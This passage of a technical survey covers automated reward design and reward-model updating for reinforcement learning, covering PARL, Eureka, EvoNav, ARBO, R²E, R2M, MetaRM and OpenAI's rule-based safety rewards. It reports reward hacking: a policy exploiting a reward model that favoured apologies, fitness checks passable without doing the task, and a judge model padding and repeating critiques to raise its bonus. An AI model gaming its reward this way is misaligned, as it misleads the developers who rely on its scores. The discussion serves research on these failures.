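Two other experiments were closer to ordinary reward modelling, because the outer loop received comparisons between pairs of clips instead of the true score. A program, rather than a person, made the comparisons.

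In *PARL*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2024) tested their algorithm on a walking robot and on two tasks for a robot arm, opening a door and pressing a button. The simulated teacher judged clips by the true reward, with randomness, short-sightedness and mistakes added to make it more like a person. The main baseline was PEBBLE, an earlier method that refits the reward model to new preferences but lacks PARL's gradient term, which accounts for how the reward affects its own training data. A second baseline, SURF, adds unlabelled clips and data augmentation to PEBBLE.

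Over five runs per task, PARL learned faster than both baselines and came close to an agent trained on the true reward. Chakraborty and colleagues report that PARL needed up to 63% fewer samples. After 500,000 steps on the door task, the PARL agent opened the door while the PEBBLE agent got stuck. This is evidence that a higher score corresponded to the intended behaviour, though it covers only one task.

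Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the improvement to PARL's extra gradient term. But they compared two complete systems, which may differ in other ways too, so the test of that term is indirect. PARL also needs second derivatives that PEBBLE does not, so using fewer samples may not reduce computation.

Shen and colleagues tested their penalty method on three Atari games, again with preferences that a program generated from the game score. They compared it with Christiano and colleagues' method and with an agent trained directly on the score. On Seaquest, the two preference-based methods reached similar scores, but the older one was less stable during training. On BeamRider and Ms. Pac-Man, the penalty method scored higher than the older method and roughly matched the agent trained on the score.

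The Atari curves average five consecutive episodes, which smooths fluctuations within a run but does not show how much the results would vary between runs. The horizontal axis counts each worker's game steps, so the curves do not compare the methods at equal computation, and the penalty method also has to train a second policy.

Shen and colleagues also ran a more controlled experiment with ten randomly generated two-player games, each with 100 states and five actions per player. One player, the leader, chose its policy knowing the other would respond with its own best policy. Both versions of the penalty method earned the leader more than a baseline in which each player simply improved its own score. The value penalty did best, and the other player's policy came close to the best response. These games test whether the method solves the two-loop problem, but they do not involve a learned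 reward model.

The main text of *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* supports its method with convergence bounds rather than simulator results.

### The true score in the outer loop

The LIRPG and BARFI experiments used the true score as the behaviour measure, so only the reward could be wrong. They test whether gradients can find a reward that helps a policy do well on a measure the designer already trusts, but not what happens when the measure is also flawed.

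The preference experiments are more realistic, but the program making the comparisons still had access to the true score. The researchers chose the kinds of mistakes in the PARL experiment. Human labellers often disagree about what is better, and they can share a misconception that nobody has thought to simulate.

Suppose the designer in the GridWorld example had mistakenly included the 50-point bonus in the behaviour measure too. An agent that passed through the centre once and then reached the goal would score 150, while one that entered the centre four times and never reached the goal would score 200. Tuning on this measure would not have led the outer loop to cancel the bonus, and the measure would have kept rising as the agent returned to the centre. Researchers could test this in a simulator by tuning the reward on the flawed measure and using the true score only to check the result.

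## Simulator experiments with searched rewards

The outer loop can search for a reward instead of following a gradient. It trains a policy on each of several rewards, then varies the rewards whose policies score best on the behaviour measure. Because search doesn't require a derivative, the reward can be any function, including computer code. Researchers in this field usually call the behaviour measure "fitness", a term from evolutionary computation.

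Searching for rewards is an older idea than the gradient methods. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, defined the best reward as the one that gives a learning agent the highest fitness. They searched over many rewards in small grid worlds and found that the best one could differ from fitness. An agent has limited time to learn, so it can help to reward a useful intermediate step. Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010), in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, evolved rewards written as small programs.

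Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) searched for rewards while the policies were still training. In *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning*, a population of agents played Capture the Flag, and each agent had its own reward weights for events such as picking up a flag. Periodically, copies of better agents replaced those that won less often, with small random changes to the copies' reward weights. This avoids a separate training run for every candidate reward but, as with LIRPG, the final rewards may not suit a new policy.

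### Eureka step by step

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, replaced random mutation with a language model that writes and revises the reward as Python code. One search works as follows:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the source code that defines the simulated environment, without its reward.
2. It writes 16 reward functions. Each returns its separate terms as well as the total. For a hand turning an object, the terms might be the object's rotation and its distance from the fingertips.
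3. A simulator running on graphics processors trains a policy on each reward.
4. The fitness function scores the policies. Eureka picks the best reward and summarises its training in text, listing the values of each term and of the fitness at regular intervals.
5. GPT-4 reads the best reward and the summary, and writes 16 revised versions.

The loop runs for five rounds, and the team ran the search five times for each task. This required up to 80 trainings per search and up to 400 per task.

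The summary matters because a fitness score can show that a reward failed but not which term caused the failure. The prompt instructs GPT-4 to rewrite the whole reward if success stays near zero, and to rescale, rewrite or drop any term that barely changes during training. On nine tasks from the Isaac Gym simulator, giving GPT-4 only the fitness scores lowered the average result by 28.6%. Revision also helped, since two rounds of 16 candidates did better than 32 first attempts.

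Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks with ten kinds of robot, and compared its rewards with those written by the researchers who had designed the tasks. They report that Eureka outperformed the human rewards on 83% of tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% appears to include ties, because in the detailed results Eureka matched or beat the human rewards on 24 of the 29 tasks: all nine Isaac Gym tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed manipulation tasks.

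The training settings favoured the human rewards, because the benchmarks' designers had tuned them for those rewards, but Eureka could choose among hundreds of candidates by their fitness. GPT-4's first attempts were worse than the human rewards on average and surpassed them only after revision. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a machine can take over the trial and error of reward design, but not that GPT-4 writes better rewards than an expert on the first try.

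### What carries over to a neural reward model

Eureka searches over reward programs, which are short functions of named quantities, so GPT-4 can identify a rotation term that is too weak and change it. A neural reward model has millions of unnamed parameters and returns a single score, so a language model can't read or edit it in the same way.

Random mutation would still work in principle, but very slowly. With a million parameters, a random change typically has only about a thousandth of the effect of an equally large change in the best direction. Testing each change takes a full training run, and measurement noise would usually hide such a small effect.

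Search becomes practical again if the designer freezes the network and adjusts only a few numbers around it, such as the weights on several reward models' scores. For the clarifying-question assistant, one number is enough: the bonus for asking. The rate of asking rises with this bonus, so the designer can start with a range from 0 to 1, train with the midpoint and discard the half that cannot contain the correct value. Seven training runs narrow the bonus to within 0.01 of the correct value, which at β = 0.1 keeps the rate within about two percentage points of the 80% target. This assumes that each run reaches the best policy and that the designer measures the rate exactly.

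A language model can also help choose such numbers. *ERFSL* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to adjust the weights on the terms of a reward for a simulated task with several objectives, including low energy use. In each round, GPT-4o received a summary of the previous results and proposed five sets of weights. When the weight on energy started 500 times too large, the search met the user's requirements after an average of 5.2 rounds, or about 26 sets of weights. The smaller GPT-4o mini needed 8.6 rounds. These averages come from five repetitions on a single task.

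### Making do with fewer trainings

Training a policy for every candidate is slow. *Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) reports average times of 23 to 134 minutes per candidate on ten two-handed manipulation tasks. At 134 minutes each, 128 candidates trained one after another would take about 12 days. Several methods from 2026 try to find good rewards with less training.

One approach is to test most candidates cheaply. Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *EvoNav*, design rewards for a robot that has to cross a crowded room, with up to 20 simulated people in it. The search has three stages:

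- In the first stage, a language model evolves eight rewards over ten generations without training any policy. Each reward ranks recorded journeys, and its score is how well this ranking agrees with a simple rule that puts success first, then progress, then avoiding collisions.
- In the second, the search trains a small policy on each reward for 8,000 steps, and the language model revises the reward in light of the results. After 16 rounds, this makes 128 short trainings.
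- In the third, each reward gets a full training of 10 million steps in each of three rounds, for a total of 24 full trainings.

The resulting robot reached its goal in 93.2% of trials in which people could change direction unpredictably. The success rate was 89.4% with an existing hand-designed reward, 86.7% with Eureka, and 91.4% with CARD, another method that screens candidates before training. Most of EvoNav's gain came before any full training, and success was already 92.9% after the second stage. The third stage reduced collisions from 5.9% to 4.5% of trials but raised timeouts from 1.4% to 2.3%.

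The low-compute tests are useful only if the rewards that score best on them would also score best after full training. As evidence that they would, Zhao and colleagues show that the scores have similar distributions at each stage. This evidence is weak, because two sets of scores can have identical distributions even if the best candidates in one are the worst in the other. Correlating the candidates' ranks at successive stages would test this directly.

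Li and colleagues instead try to learn more from each full training run. They logged a search on seven tasks and found that 77% of 684 candidates neither improved on the best reward so far nor appeared in any later prompt, so the language model never learned from them. Their system, ARBO, gives a language-model agent the complete record, including the values of each reward term during training and error messages from crashed code. The agent searches this record with ordinary programming tools, keeps notes and decides what to try next. A separate program trains the policies and records the scores, so the agent cannot alter them. A fixed schedule determines when the agent starts from scratch instead of refining its best reward.

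With 128 trainings per task, ARBO's best rewards averaged 91.8% success on the ten manipulation tasks, while those of Eureka, the best of the five rival methods, averaged 79.2%. (The 29.9% improvement in the paper's abstract is relative to the average of all five rivals.) After 64 trainings, ARBO was already ahead of the rivals' final results. Its advantage was largest in running a simulated power grid, where most rivals could not prevent a blackout in any of the 16 four-week scenarios. It almost disappeared in controlling traffic lights, where the simulator gives feedback on delays at every step. ARBO also read about 45 times as much text per candidate as Eureka, so an equal number of trainings does not mean equal total computation.

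*R²E* (Chang, Liu et al., 2026) keeps Eureka's budget of 16 candidates in each of five rounds but divides the work among three roles. An Explorer proposes unusual rewards, a Guardian makes cautious repairs to the best one, and an Evolver combines two good ones. All three draw on a pool of the five best rewards found so far, whereas Eureka builds only on the best reward from the previous round. The first round has no roles. Over the next four rounds, the Explorer's share of the 16 candidates falls from 12 to eight, then four, then none. On a task of taking the cap off a pen, this schedule achieved 90% success, compared with 73% for a fixed division of the work.

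R²E averaged 2.49 on six Isaac Gym tasks and Eureka averaged 1.46, on a scale where 0 is the result of training on the bare task score and 1 is the result of training on the human-written reward. Most of this difference comes from one task, opening a drawer. The policy trained on the human-written reward succeeded only 12% of the time, so R²E's success rate of 100% counts as a score of 8.13. Without that task, the averages are 1.36 for R²E and 1.13 for Eureka.

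| Method | Tasks | Full trainings in one search | Cheaper tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka, Ma and colleagues | 29 robot tasks | 80 (400 with restarts) | None |
| EvoNav, Zhao and colleagues | Crowd navigation | 24 | Ranking of recorded journeys, 128 short trainings |
| ARBO, Li and colleagues | 19 tasks in four fields | 128 (72 for walking robots) | None |
| R²E, Chang and colleagues | 14 robot tasks | 80 | None |

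The counts can't be used to rank efficiency, because a full training can take minutes on one task and hours on another. On four graphics cards, R²E's 80 trainings took 46 minutes for a hovering quadcopter and 12 hours for a pair of hands holding a kettle and a bucket.

The rankings of older methods also differ between papers. Eureka did better than two later methods, REvolve and RF-Agent, in Li and colleagues' manipulation experiments, but worse than both in Chang and colleagues' Isaac Gym experiments. The two teams used different language models, and Li and colleagues ran Eureka with four candidates per round instead of 16. Neither ranking can be assumed to hold for a new task.

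### Why the winner looks better than it is

Training is random, so a search that trains once on each candidate and keeps the highest score selects partly for luck. The same selection error favoured LIRPG in its Atari comparison.

Suppose 16 rewards are equally good and their measured scores are normally distributed around the true value with a standard deviation of s. The highest of the 16 scores is then on average 1.77s too high. For example, if every reward truly gives 60% success and s is 5 percentage points, the highest score will be about 69% on average. The error grows slowly with the number of candidates, to about 2.4s for 80 and 2.6s for 128.

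Real candidates differ in quality, which reduces the error but does not remove it. If their true quality varies as much as the noise does, the top score among 16 is about 2.5s above the average, and half of that lead is due to noise.

Selection error can also mislead the search, because later candidates are variations on earlier winners. Eureka builds each round on a single winner, which may have scored well by chance, but it chooses again in the next round. R²E's pool retains both good rewards and those that scored well by chance. A reward enters the pool because of its score and leaves only when better-scoring rewards replace it.

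To correct the estimate, the designer can train new policies on the winning reward with random seeds not used in the search. (A seed is a number that determines the random choices in a run.) The average of five such runs is not biased by the selection, and its standard error is about 0.45s. These runs do not improve the choice of reward. For that, the designer has to retrain several finalists, which takes more compute. Using the same seed for every candidate does not solve the problem, because a seed that suits one reward may not suit another.

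Ma and colleagues retrained on Eureka's final rewards five times. However, for each run they reported the best of ten checkpoints (saved versions of the policy), which reintroduces a little selection. They did the same for the human rewards, so this probably has little effect on the comparison.

Chang and colleagues also re-evaluated R²E's winners on five seeds, which makes their results on larger searches more convincing. Success on the pen task rose from 60% with 20 candidates to 90% with 80 and 95% with 120. Picking lucky candidates could not by itself raise scores this much on new runs. But they also tried five pool sizes, and the one used in their main comparison was the best on all four tasks they checked. If they chose it for that reason, the comparison still favours R²E slightly.

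Li and colleagues used seed 0 throughout the search, and their main results for manipulation are the highest scores from that search. They also trained with the winning rewards on five further seeds, but used these runs only to plot progress during training. Selection error affected all six methods, so it partly cancels out when they are compared. It may not cancel completely, because a method that produces many good candidates has more chances of a lucky score near the top. ARBO's lead of almost 13 points over Eureka may well be real, but the search scores alone do not show how much of it would remain in new runs.

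The issue matters more for EvoNav, which leads CARD by only 1.9 points. Zhao and colleagues do not describe retraining on the winning reward with fresh seeds. Their main results list success rates of 93.2% for EvoNav and 89.4% for the hand-designed reward, but a separate comparison of language models lists 91.2% and 84.3%. These differences of 2.0 and 5.1 points between the two tables make a 1.9-point lead hard to interpret.

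Fresh seeds show whether a result was lucky, but a reward can also be overfitted to the situations used to select it. A clean test for overfitting requires situations that neither loop has used and that the designer uses only once, after the search has ended. Li and colleagues describe the 16 power-grid scenarios as held out, but the search chose the winning reward by its score on them, so a clean test would need a further set.

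### The fitness score is the real specification

These searches keep whichever reward raises the fitness score most, so the fitness function has to measure what the designer wants. If it measures something else, no amount of retraining will help.

Search offers some protection against bad rewards. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026), which proposes a rival method, examined Eureka's rewards on 20 dexterous manipulation tasks. With 10.4% of the rewards, the agent earned a high reward while failing the task, and another 21.2% gave it no useful signal. An accurate fitness function gives such rewards low scores, so the search discards them, but it keeps a bad reward if the fitness function has the same flaw.

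Several of the fitness functions in Eureka's experiments can be satisfied without completing the task. In one task, the goal is to pour water from a kettle into a bucket, but the fitness function checks only that the spout is within 0.05 units of the bucket. A policy that holds the kettle there without tipping it counts as a complete success. In another, the hands have to put an object into a bucket, but getting it within 0.2 units of the bucket is enough. These exploits are hypothetical, but they limit what a high score can show. ARBO reached 99.9% on the kettle task, where success also depends on distances and orientations, so this figure does not establish that any water ended up in the bucket.

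In EvoNav, the behaviour did change. Its robot reached the goal more often and collided with fewer people than the robot trained on the hand-designed reward, but it spent 7.7% of the time in places where people were about to walk, compared with 4.2% for the other robot. When people moved more predictably, the figures were 8.9% and 3.1%. This measurement was available to the language model during the second and third stages, but the rule that guided the first stage did not include it. Eureka and CARD produced robots that intruded almost as much. A designer who cares about pedestrians' comfort would have to give intrusion more weight in the fitness score or reject any reward whose robot intrudes more than a set limit.

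Ma and colleagues addressed this problem in an experiment that replaced the fitness score with a person's feedback. The task was to make a simulated humanoid run, with fitness measured as the distance covered in each step. GPT-4 revised the reward using a person's written comments on how the humanoid moved, rather than training statistics. The team then showed 20 other people videos of the resulting policy and of the one from Eureka's best automatic reward. A large majority preferred the first, which Ma and colleagues describe as having a safer and more stable gait. It ran somewhat slower, so the other reward would have won on fitness. Commenting in every round takes a person's time, but a designer could catch some of these failures in less time by watching videos of the final candidates before choosing one.

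## Language-model experiments that update the reward model during training

No program can compute a true score for most language-model replies, so researchers judge their results by human labels or another model's ratings. They also have to deal with the policy's replies changing during training while the reward model stays the same. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reward model that had accidentally learned to score apologies highly. The policy persistently exploited this, and training collapsed.

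### Refitting by hand

The common manual fix is to sample replies from the current policy, label its failures, retrain the reward model with the new labels, and train the policy again. Christiano and colleagues used a version of this loop for robots and Atari games.

Fresh samples help because they contain the mistakes that training has made common. In the earlier three-reply example, the reward model wrongly scored a poor reply above a good one. Only about 4% of the pairs of different replies sampled from the untrained model compare those two. After training with β = 0.01, nearly all such pairs do, so almost every new label helps correct the mistake.

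Refitting can also change scores that nobody meant to change, because a neural reward model uses the same parameters to score many replies. Suppose people compare clarifying questions with long answers and always prefer the questions. Because the questions are also shorter, the labels don't show whether people preferred them for asking or for being brief. If the reward model has one weight for asking and one for brevity, gradient descent raises both equally.

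Suppose the refit raises the gap between questions and long answers by 0.358. Half of that increase, 0.179, is a bonus for brevity. At β = 0.1, this bonus multiplies the odds of a short answer over a long one by six, even on clear requests. A policy that gave the short answer 20% of the time would now give it 60%.

To prevent this, the designer can add pairs that differ in only one of the two features and keep older comparisons in the data. Scoring a set of unrelated replies before and after the refit would reveal other unintended changes.

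Refitting can also widen the gaps between reward scores. For an obvious failure on which labellers agree 95% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a gap of about 2.9, compared with about 1 for 73% agreement. A reward model fitted mainly to obvious failures may therefore push the policy much further from the reference model, unless the designer also raises β.

Labelling takes people's time, and Huang and colleagues consider retraining a whole reward model at every step too resource-intensive. Several recent designs automate parts of the training loop. They differ most importantly in where the signal for adjusting the reward comes from.

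### Learning from the reward model's own scores

Huang and colleagues' method, R2M, needs no new labels. An ordinary reward model uses a language model to turn a reply into a list of numbers and a small final layer, the scoring head, to turn that list into a score. R2M adds a module that takes the policy's hidden states, the numbers the policy computes internally as it processes the reply, and mixes information from them into the reward model's list. The original list has all the weight at first and 60% or 70% at the end, depending on the policy.

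After each policy update, R2M pairs the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring replies in each group, which usually contains eight replies to one prompt. It refits the new module and the scoring head to these pairs, treating the higher-scoring reply as preferred, and leaves the language model inside the reward model unchanged. A second term in the objective makes the top scores in each group stand out more.

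The reward model supplies its own labels, so the signal is not independent. In the three-reply example, R2M would label the poor reply as the winner and the fair one as the loser, which would increase the error. Huang and colleagues use only the highest and lowest scores to make the labels more reliable. This helps if the errors are random, but a reply that exploits a systematic error is likely to get the highest score.

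The experiments used RLOO to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset of comparisons labelled by AI. RLOO is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares each reply's reward with the average for the other replies to the same prompt. The trained policies were tested on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares each reply with one from a reference model. The table gives the win rates for Llama, corrected for the judge's preference for long replies.

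| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Frozen | 28.4% |
| Frozen, after extra training on UltraFeedback comparisons | 30.5% |
| Scoring head updated, no hidden states | 31.0% |
| Hidden states added, never updated | 24.4% |
| R2M with random noise in place of hidden states | 25.4% |
| R2M without the pair labels | 31.5% |
| R2M without the term that separates scores | 32.3% |
| Full R2M | 34.5% |

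The hidden states contain useful information, since R2M did worse than a frozen reward model when noise replaced them. But they help only if the reward model learns to use them. Without the pair labels, R2M still kept about half its gain, so part of the benefit may come from clearer differences between scores. This would fit Razin and colleagues' finding that a reward model can rank replies correctly and still make training slow if the replies' scores are too close.

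Multiplying all the scores by a constant would not explain R2M's gain in win rate, because the gain was just as large with GRPO, an algorithm that divides rewards by their spread within each group and so cancels the constant. The Llama policy's replies also became shorter with R2M, so a preference for longer replies is a less likely explanation.

### Learning from human critiques

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a signal from outside the reward model. The policy is a judge, a language model that reads two replies, writes a critique and chooses between them. Because there are only two choices, a judge can pick correctly for bad reasons. When the judge picked the right reply, its critique was flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% of the time for a specialised judge with 7 billion parameters.

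The judge therefore receives a reward of 1 for a correct choice, plus a bonus if GPT-5 mini finds that its critique makes largely the same main points as a human critique. Human critiques exist for only about 36,000 of the 164,000 training examples, so a second model, MetaRM, learns to predict the bonus for the rest.

In the online version, each round works as follows:

1. The current judge writes new critiques.
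2. GPT-5 mini compares them with the human critiques, where these exist.
3. MetaRM learns from the results.
4. The updated MetaRM scores the critiques for the remaining examples.
5. The judge learns from both sets of rewards.

MetaRM adjusts to the judge's latest critiques before scoring them. Its signal depends on GPT-5 mini, not on its own predictions. This comparison method was right on 86% of 49 critiques that the researchers labelled by hand. With so few examples, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 93%.

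To test the updates, Wang and colleagues hid the human critiques for half of one dataset and trained two judges based on distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the judges' average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

| Reward where human critiques are missing | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choice only | 53.5% | 61.7% |
| Correct choice and frozen MetaRM | 54.9% | 62.7% |
| Correct choice and updated MetaRM | 55.5% | 63.6% |
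| Correct choice and MetaRM updated too quickly | 54.1% | Not reported |
| Updated MetaRM only | 55.8% | 61.4% |

Updating MetaRM added less than a percentage point for either judge, and about three quarters of the Llama gain came from one benchmark. The first row is also a weak baseline because it gives the bonus on only half of the examples, which the team found to be worse than giving no bonus.

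In the main experiment, which used all 164,000 examples, Wang and colleagues report an average of 64.8% for the 7-billion-parameter judge trained with the bonus and 61.6% for the same judge trained without it. But the seven scores they list for the judge trained with the bonus average 63.4%, so the gain appears to be 1.8 points instead of 3.2.

Both judges also served as reward models for training another policy. According to four judge models, the policy trained with the critique-trained judge won 52% of comparisons on average and lost 39%. This suggests that learning from critiques produces a better reward model, but the comparison does not measure how much the online updates contributed.

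### A shaping term learned in advance

*Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chu, 2026) describes MeRLa, a method that adjusts the reward before policy training begins. MeRLa adds a term computed by a small neural network to an existing reward model's score. It trains this network on preferred and rejected replies from 64 groups of tasks, with one extra objective that keeps the rewards varied and another that keeps the added term close to potential-based shaping. It then freezes the network while the policy trains.

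Chu describes this as a two-loop method whose inner loop trains a policy on each task, but the algorithm in the paper trains no policy while it fits the network. The network therefore learns only from preference labels and gets no information about how a policy trained on the result behaves. Those labels do not depend on the existing reward model's scores. But Chu uses no additional human labels, so the new term could share that reward model's blind spots.

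Chu also claims that the shaping cannot change which policy is best, but this is guaranteed only if all finished replies have the same potential. The potentials cancel along the reply except for the one at the end, which belongs to the finished reply that the policy chooses. If these final potentials can differ, the shaping can represent any bonus, including one for apologies. If they must be equal, the shaping cannot help the network distinguish good replies from bad ones, which its main objective requires.

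Chu reports that, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the policy, MeRLa raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 84.3% to 90.8% and accuracy on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, from 44.5% to 53.4%, averaged over three runs. However, Chu gives the same Llama model a win rate of 61.0% before any further training, whereas Huang and colleagues give 22.9% on the same measure. The gains are weak evidence until this large difference is explained.

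Chu's shaping network also takes hidden states as input, but from a frozen copy of the original model. Taking them from the changing policy instead lowered the win rate to 87.1%. This need not contradict R2M's results. R2M keeps refitting the module that reads the hidden states, whereas the inputs to Chu's network in that test grew less and less like those it was trained on.

### Steering toward good examples

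R2M and online MetaRM are designed to keep the reward useful as the policy changes, and MeRLa is designed to make it more informative in advance. None of them has a step that adjusts the reward until the trained policy shows a chosen amount of some behaviour. An accurate reward model does not by itself ensure that amount. In an earlier example, a reward model that correctly predicted a 70% preference for clarifying questions produced an assistant that asked them 99.8% of the time.

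A designer can run the outer loop by hand, steering training towards the target behaviour by measuring it after each round and choosing the next labels accordingly. For instance, the designer could collect more comparisons that favour asking a clarifying question until the assistant asks one on 80% of ambiguous requests.

*From Data to Rewards* (Benechehab, Singer and colleagues, 2025) automates this kind of steering for a designer who has good examples but no comparisons or scores. The inner loop trains a policy on a reward for matching the examples, plus a bonus for randomness. The outer loop adjusts the reward to make the trained policy more likely to produce the examples. The examples do not depend on the reward, so they provide an independent signal for adjusting it.

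They solve the problem exactly for outputs that are normally distributed around a linear prediction. With a single number as output, the reward is

−u(ŷ − y)²

where ŷ is the policy's output, y is the example, and u sets the penalty for distance. If the bonus for randomness has strength λ, the best policy's outputs have variance λ/(2u). The examples are most probable when this equals their own variance, σ², so the best u is λ/(2σ²). For example, if λ is 0.1 and the examples have a standard deviation of 2, u should be 0.0125. If u were four times as large, the policy would have the right average but only half the standard deviation.

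In a test on synthetic data, a neural network trained on this reward fitted the data as well as one trained directly on the examples, and matched the examples' mean and variance sooner. The researchers set the reward using the known noise level, so the outer loop did not have to find it. They apply the wider framework to tabular classification and model-based reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how well it would work for language models.

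For the clarifying-question assistant, the examples could be replies to ambiguous requests, with 80% of the replies asking a question. The outer loop would then favour a policy that asks 80% of the time, which again requires a reward gap of 0.358. This objective also corrects an excessive gap much faster than the earlier squared loss. At a gap of 1.06, the derivative of the log-probability is (0.8 − p)/β, or about −2, compared with 0.0009 for the squared loss.

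A designer could also train directly on the examples. Both methods have the same policy as their exact solution, so any advantage must come from the training process. Benechehab and colleagues cite evidence that reinforcement learning preserves a model's earlier abilities better than training on examples. With a flexible reward model, the outer loop might fit the particular examples without capturing when a question is appropriate, so the designer should test for this on held-out examples.

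### Adopting the policy's errors

The main objection to updating a reward model during training is that the model may learn to reward its policy's mistakes. The risk is clearest for R2M, because no outside label corrects a wrong ranking. Yet its reward model's accuracy on 1,024 test comparisons from UltraFeedback rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with the Qwen policy and to 78.6% with the Llama policy. If the updates had only reinforced existing mistakes, accuracy on these separately labelled pairs would probably not have risen. However, the pairs came from a fixed dataset, not the trained policies, so they may not include the kinds of replies those policies had learned to produce to exploit the reward model.

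The summarisation experiments suggest that self-labelling can also make results worse. GPT-4 preferred a 2.8-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the reference summaries in 75.3% of comparisons when the policy was trained with RLOO and a frozen reward model. R2M raised this to 81.6%, but updating only the scoring head on the reward model's own labels lowered it to 66.9%.

The hidden states might help a reward model detect exploitation. Huang and colleagues sorted replies by hand into reward-exploiting and normal ones, then measured how similar their hidden states were. The average similarity was 0.67 among exploiting replies, 0.75 among normal ones and 0.45 between the two kinds. A reward model could use this difference if it had labels for exploitation, which R2M does not collect.

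Wang and colleagues checked MetaRM more directly by comparing its scores throughout training with Gemini 2.5 Pro's assessment of how well the judge's critiques matched human ones, using examples outside the training set. The frozen MetaRM became less accurate as the judge changed, while the updated one stayed accurate. Gemini played no part in training MetaRM, so this is good evidence that the updates did more than make MetaRM agree with GPT-5 mini.

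But an independent signal can be exploited too. At first, the team measured only how many of the human critique's points the judge covered, and the judge learned to write far too many points. The team then switched to a measure that also penalised extra points. After long training, the judge began repeating critiques, which raised its bonus while its choices became less accurate. Updating MetaRM could not have fixed this, because the signal used to train MetaRM also rewarded the repetition. The team instead prompted GPT-5 mini to check for repeated points first.

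The reward for a correct choice provides some protection because it comes from human preference labels, not from MetaRM. When Wang and colleagues removed this reward, leaving only MetaRM, the Llama judge's accuracy on RewardBench 2, one of the seven benchmarks, fell from 52.0% to 35.6%. The Qwen judge's overall accuracy rose slightly, so the amount of protection depends on the model.

R2M has no comparable check during training. Its reward model gave higher scores than the frozen one, and the policy moved further from the reference model. Huang and colleagues see this as a sign of more effective training, but a reward model that had learned to reward errors could produce the same pattern. A better test would start with a known error in the reward model, such as a bonus for needless apologies, and compare frozen, self-labelled and human-labelled versions. Researchers could track whether the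 bonus grew or shrank and have people judge the policy's replies at regular intervals.

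## Language-model experiments that search over reward rules and weights

The parameters of a neural reward model do not show a person why a reply scored high or low. A designer can instead build the reward from parts that people can read. Each part is a statement, such as "the reply asks which film the user means". A grader, usually another language model, decides whether the statement is true, and the reward is a weighted sum of the grader's answers. Researchers call a list of such statements a rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives a common form of the reward:

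R(x, y) = [w₁s₁ + … + w_K s_K] / [w₁ + … + w_K]

Here s_k is 1 if reply y to prompt x satisfies statement k and 0 otherwise, and w_k is the statement's weight. With weights of 3, 1 and 1, a reply that satisfies the first two statements scores 0.8. Tuning this reward means changing the statements or the weights, and both are few enough to search.

### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) give an early large-scale example in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. Their reward model was trained only on judgements of helpfulness, with no unsafe requests in its data, and they wanted a policy that refused unsafe requests without refusing safe ones.

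They began with a written policy on erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. It assigns each request one of three responses: a brief refusal, a more sympathetic refusal (for self-harm), or compliance. The team broke these down into yes-or-no statements, such as "contains a short apology" and "contains judgmental language". A grader model reads the prompt and the reply, and the probability it gives to the word "yes" becomes a feature. Further features combine several statements into classes that run from "ideal" to "disallowed". The total reward is

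R(x, y) = r(x, y) + w₁f₁(x, y) + … + w_N f_N(x, y)

where r is the helpfulness model's score, the f's are the features (18 to 23 of them, depending on the type of response) and the w's are their weights.

To fit the weights, the team had a model write four replies of known rank to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that calls for a refusal, these were a perfect refusal, two flawed ones and a reply with the disallowed content. The fit minimises

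max(0, 1 + R(worse reply) − R(better reply))

averaged over pairs. Suppose the helpfulness model gives a harmful answer 1.5 and a perfect refusal 0.2. The loss for that pair reaches zero only when the rules add at least 2.3 more to the refusal than to the harmful answer. The fit takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. People labelled only 518 replies, which the team used to improve the grader's prompts.

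The team compared three policies, and researchers who did not know which policy had written which reply judged the results.

| Training data and reward | Replies without disallowed content | Safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Helpfulness and human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Helpfulness and rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Training with the rules produced slightly less safe behaviour than training with human labels, but avoided most of the unnecessary refusals. On 790 real user prompts that a moderation model had flagged as unsafe, a separate safety classifier found no violation in 85.7%, 98.8% and 95.2% of replies respectively. The separate classifier is an important check because many of the team's automatic tests used the same grader as training.

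Fitting the weights doesn't involve a policy, so it controls the ranking of replies but not how often the policy gives each one. The fit requires the better reply's reward to lead by 1, whatever β is. Under the formula for the best policy, that lead multiplies the odds of the better reply by 2.7 at β = 1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

An experiment with hand-set weights shows that their size affects the policy's behaviour. With small weights, a smaller policy avoided disallowed content in 96.2% of replies and answered 90.3% of safe requests. Multiplying every weight by ten changed these figures to 98.6% and 87.7%. The fitted weights gave 94.5% and 93.7%, a balance that a designer who cared most about safety might not have chosen. (Two column headings in the appendix table appear to be swapped. The figures here assume that they are, which agrees with the paper's text.)

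OpenAI announced in *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* that it had used rule-based rewards. According to The Decoder's *Rule-Based Rewards*, OpenAI has used them since the launch of GPT-4.

### A proposer that learns from trained policies

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, score each reward by the policy it produces. Eureka did this too, but the GPT-4 model that wrote its rewards never changed. In DERL, as the newer method is known, training also updates the model that writes the rewards, called the proposer. Each outer step works as follows:

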